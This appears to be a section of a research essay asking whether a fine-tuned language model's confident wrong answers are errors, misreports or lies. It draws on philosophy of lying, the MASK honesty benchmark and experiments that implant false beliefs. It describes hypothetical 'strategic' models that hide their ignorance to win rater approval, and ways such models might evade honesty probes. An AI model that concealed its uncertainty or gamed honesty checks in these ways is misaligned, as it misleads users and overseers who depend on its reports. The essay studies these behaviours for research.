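These figures don't show whether a released model's remaining errors come from SFT on unknown facts. Becker and colleagues note that Qwen's data mixture and intermediate checkpoints are not available, and that its benchmark scores may benefit from test material in the training data. Even the OLMo checkpoints show only what each stage changed, because the developers didn't vary how many of the SFT facts were unknown to the base model. To measure how much of the effect remains, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a model on known facts and another on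 unknown facts, put both through the same later stages, and then compare their errors and refusals.

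## Whether a trained confident answer is a misreport

Three fine-tuned models could answer "Louisiana" to the Benedict question without hedging, each for a different reason. An unaware model has lost the signal that it doesn't know, so its activations look much the same for Benedict as for Paris. A disconnected model still has the signal, and a probe can read it, but the signal doesn't affect the reply. A strategic model uses the signal to detect that it lacks an answer, then picks a plausible state and leaves out the doubt because training rewarded replies that sounded sure.

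A car's fuel gauge can similarly show a full tank wrongly because the sensor has failed, because its wire has come loose, or because a seller rigged it to impress buyers. Real models may combine these three kinds of failure, and the probe experiments don't yet show which kind SFT on unknown facts produces.

### What lying requires

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. Under the traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement may be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

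Neither the unaware model nor the disconnected model lies in this sense. SFT rewarded them for matching the target text, regardless of its effect on a reader, so this training gave them no intention to make anyone believe that Benedict is in Louisiana. It also isn't clear that they believe the statement is false. If a model gives Louisiana a probability of 20% and spreads the rest over other states, its answer is probably wrong by its own estimate, but that is weaker than a settled belief that the answer is wrong.

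The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records less demanding definitions. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement to be true. Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they assert a claim without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true, which describes the Benedict case rather well. Both also deny that a liar must intend to deceive. On their view, a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant has lied, even if he hopes nobody believes him. *Lying and Deception* raises the possibility that, even if Carson and Shiffrin are right, the standard definition still captures the type of lie philosophers mainly care about.

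The strategic model lies by these looser definitions, since it registers that it has no answer and asserts one anyway. The disconnected model is harder to classify. A person who has no view on a question usually acts accordingly, for instance by looking up the answer. If the signal in the disconnected model influences nothing, only a researcher with a probe can use it, and it seems odd to call the model agnostic on that basis. The case for calling its answer a lie is stronger if the signal affects other behaviour, such as the model's reply when someone asks whether it knows where Benedict is.

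### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a different fault in his essay *On Bullshit*. A lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that bullshit need not misrepresent either, but that the speaker tries to hide what he is up to. A student who writes fluently about a book he hasn't read may get some of it right, but he is trying to make his guesses look like knowledge of the book.

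Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They call output "soft" bullshit if it comes from a speaker with no concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about his agenda. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers aimed for convincing text. They argue more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind, because its function of imitating a human speaker might count as an intention.

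The label fits the answer "Louisiana" from all three models. Hicks and his co-authors apply it to correct outputs too, so it also fits "France" in answer to the Paris question. It can't describe what SFT on unknown facts changes.

A narrower version is more useful here. One could call a model indifferent to truth on some type of question if it would give the same answer whatever facts it had stored. Ungrounded answering is indifferent in this sense, but unhedged answering is not. The strategic model isn't indifferent to its own ignorance, since it must detect that ignorance to hide it. It presents a guess as a memory, which is close to what Frankfurt had in mind.

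### Definitions written for AI systems

Evans and colleagues define an AI lie, without mentioning intention, as a falsehood chosen because it benefits the speaker, by a process that gives little or no weight to truth. Ordinary SFT on correct answers does not select falsehoods for anyone's benefit, so the unaware and disconnected models don't lie by this definition. Whether the strategic model lies depends on how it was rewarded. If raters approved of whatever sounded right, training selected "Louisiana" for their approval, and the answer is a lie. If only correct answers were rewarded, training favoured the state most likely to be correct, so "Louisiana" is an honest attempt, though the lack of expressed doubt may still mislead people.

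They also propose a standard that applies to all three models. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the AI systems of its day should have been able to tell that it was too likely to be false. The standard depends on what systems of the time can do, so a statement can be negligent even if the model that made it has lost its own signal. Other models have learned to decline many questions of this kind, so a flat "Louisiana" would probably count as negligent.

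Evans and colleagues prefer to regulate truthfulness partly because an honesty standard leaves a loophole for what they call strategic delusion. If developers reward falsehoods and check only for honesty, a system has an incentive to believe the falsehoods. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem by accident. An honesty test that compares a model's answers with a probe's output would detect the disconnected model. But if further training erased the signal the probe reads, the model would pass even though its answers were no truer.

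*Alignment for Honesty* gives a definition that a program can apply. Let $k$ be 1 if the model knows the answer to a question and −1 if it doesn't. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The response is honest if

$$k \times c = 1$$

For Benedict, $k$ is −1, so only "I don't know" passes. "Louisiana" scores 0 whichever model gives it, because the definition estimates knowledge from the accuracy of sampled answers, not from what happens inside the network. A correct guess of "Hubbard County" also fails, with a score of −1. The definition is a sensible target for training, but it can't be used to tell whether a wrong answer is an error or a lie.

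Forgotten facts show why the difference matters. If a model knew where Milan was before fine-tuning and now answers "Greece", the formula gives 0 again. But the paper's honesty scores don't penalise answers that go from right to wrong, because it treats forgetting as separate from dishonesty. Li and colleagues, by contrast, count wrong answers presented confidently as dishonest behaviour. Their two requirements still distinguish the unaware model, which lacks self-knowledge, from the strategic model, which has it but fails to express it.

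### What a flat answer conveys

The answer "Louisiana" contains no words about confidence, so it misreports what the model knows only if a listener can reasonably take an answer without a hedge as a sign of knowledge.

Between people this is usually reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a speaker asserts something only if he believes that the conditions justify the listener in thinking the speaker accepts it. They apply this to Kant's example of a thief who grabs a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. The man says he has none. On their account he does not lie, because he believes the thief has no good reason to expect the truth and so he asserts nothing.

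What users can infer from a chatbot's answer depends on how it handles other questions. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the model was right on 81% of the questions it answered when it declined 40 it was unsure about, but on only 52.5% when it answered everything. A user who had learned to trust its unhedged answers while it still declined some questions would be badly misled once it stopped declining. If the user knew that it never declined, an unhedged answer would give them no information about its confidence.

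Whether a confident answer claims knowledge also depends on the format. When the base model named Louisiana, it had just processed four solved questions, each followed by a bare place name. A student who marks B in a multiple-choice exam does not claim to know that B is right, and most of the short-answer tests of forgotten facts were similar. *Alignment for Honesty* uses a prompt that explicitly allows the model to apologise and decline, so a flat answer there comes closer to claiming knowledge. The biographies are a clearer case still, because the model that described the archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer had room to express doubt, and a reader had no reason to think that it was taking a test.

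The argument that a flat answer reports confidence is therefore fairly strong for a chat assistant that sometimes declines, and weak for most benchmarks.

### Misreporting without an intention

A misreport doesn't require an intention. A broken fuel gauge misreports the level in the tank without intending anything. A model's confident tone can also mislead, even though SFT never gave the tone the purpose of showing what the model knows, as a gauge is meant to show the fuel level. In the demonstrators' answers, a confident tone usually went with knowledge, and readers rely on that connection, so a model that copies the tone without the knowledge will regularly mislead them.

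That makes its answers misleading, but they misreport what it knows only if the network still has some record of this. The table applies this condition to the three models, and its middle columns list what researchers would expect to observe.

| Model | A probe finds the signal | Model declines the right questions when the prompt penalises errors | What "Louisiana" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | No | A sincere error about what it knows |
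| Disconnected | Yes | No | A misreport without intent |
| Strategic | Yes | Yes | A lie, if lying doesn't require a conscious intention |

The unaware model's reply doesn't contradict anything in its internal state. If its network has come to treat Benedict as a familiar name, the reply's confident tone even matches that state, even though the familiarity is misplaced. Calling the reply sincere is still generous, because the model may have no belief about Benedict.

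Whether the strategic model's answer is a lie depends on why training favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Livingstone Smith's definition of lying, which covers any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. If raters preferred confident guesses because they mistook them for knowledge, the habit of guessing survived training because it concealed the model's ignorance. Concealment is then part of the habit's function, even if the model never represents what the raters believe. If the model does represent their beliefs and chooses its answer to change them, the traditional definition of lying may apply too. Showing that it does so would require evidence beyond a probe for missing knowledge.

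People may also bear some responsibility. Under the traditional definition, a person can lie through a machine, so a developer who deliberately trains a model to give confident answers that the developer believes are false could be lying to the model's users. A developer who fine-tunes on correct answers without knowing about the side effect is not lying.

### The objection that models have no beliefs

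*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* presents the objection that it is a category error to accuse language models such as ChatGPT of bullshit. On this view, Frankfurt's concept applies only to epistemic agents, meaning beings that can know things and care about truth, and language models are not such agents. The same reasoning would rule out saying that they lie or make honest mistakes.

*The MASK Benchmark* accepts that a model without beliefs can't lie, but argues that models have beliefs in a modest sense. It cites evidence that a model that stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, uses it consistently across prompts. In its own tests, larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions.

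This is decent evidence for well-known facts, but it hardly supports attributing a belief about Benedict to a model whose answers ranged from New Mexico to Washington, so the critics are probably right here. Their objection doesn't undermine the claim that the disconnected model misreports, however, because a misreport requires only a measurable state in the network and a reply that doesn't reflect it. The drawback of this thin notion is that the model is no more to blame for a misreport than a faulty gauge is for a wrong reading, and it is up to the developer to decide what to do about it.

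### Comparing statements with beliefs

Each of the roughly 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark* pairs a factual proposition with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompt, one of which tests whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data. The model also answers three neutrally worded questions about the proposition, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts them under pressure counts as a lie. If they conflict, the model counts as having no belief, so its statement can't be a lie.

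Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the result shows why a rise in correct answers can't be used to measure honesty.

A test of this kind would probably show that the base model had no belief about Benedict, since its answers varied with the prompt. After SFT, a model might answer "Louisiana" to every neutral question and again under pressure. Its answer under pressure would then match its apparent belief, so it would count as honest. The method works when pressure makes a model depart from its usual answer, but a model that learned to misreport in SFT gives the misreport as its usual answer. The benchmark also counts only explicit falsehoods, not withheld information such as the model's doubt.

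The scenario supplies the intention to mislead, and the researchers don't check whether the model has it. They did follow up GPT-4o's answers by removing the pressure and asking, in effect, whether each answer had been truthful. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. A similar question could help identify the strategic model, which might admit to guessing once confidence no longer brought a reward. It would be less informative about a disconnected model, whose replies about itself may not depend on the signal either.

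### Evidence of a new false belief

Asking a model neutral questions can only show that it repeats an answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat a false fact as knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the parameters, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

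One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether models used the fact in other tasks, the researchers asked them to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate its maintenance budget. In one challenge, they warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the network represented the implanted claim as true.

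Models fine-tuned on the documents usually passed these tests, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Directly edited models did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Standard truth probes still classified most of the prompted claims as true, so a probe alone would have suggested a belief that the models often gave up under questioning.

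Even the document-trained models could be inconsistent. One used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text. In a stricter probe test, Slocum and colleagues searched for any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most of the implanted facts but not for the most plausible ones. They warn that such a direction need not indicate disbelief, because unusual wording in the training documents can also produce it.

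These tests could also separate false beliefs from failed recall among the forgotten facts. A model that believes Milan is in Greece should plan a train journey there from Athens as a domestic trip, and defend the claim when told that Milan is in Lombardy.

The equivalent for Benedict would be to ask which parish it is in (Louisiana has parishes instead of counties) or how high its winter heating bills are. Researchers would have to ask the base model the same questions, because it sometimes guessed Louisiana too. A deep false belief would be surprising, because no training example places Benedict in Louisiana and SFT on short answers provides little variety. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason implanted facts spread to new tasks.

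The same approach could test whether a model falsely believes that it knows the answer. Researchers could give it a search tool and a task that depends on where Benedict is. A model unaware of the gap in its knowledge would use Louisiana without searching. A model that searches for Benedict but not for Paris still detects the gap, whatever it answers when asked directly.
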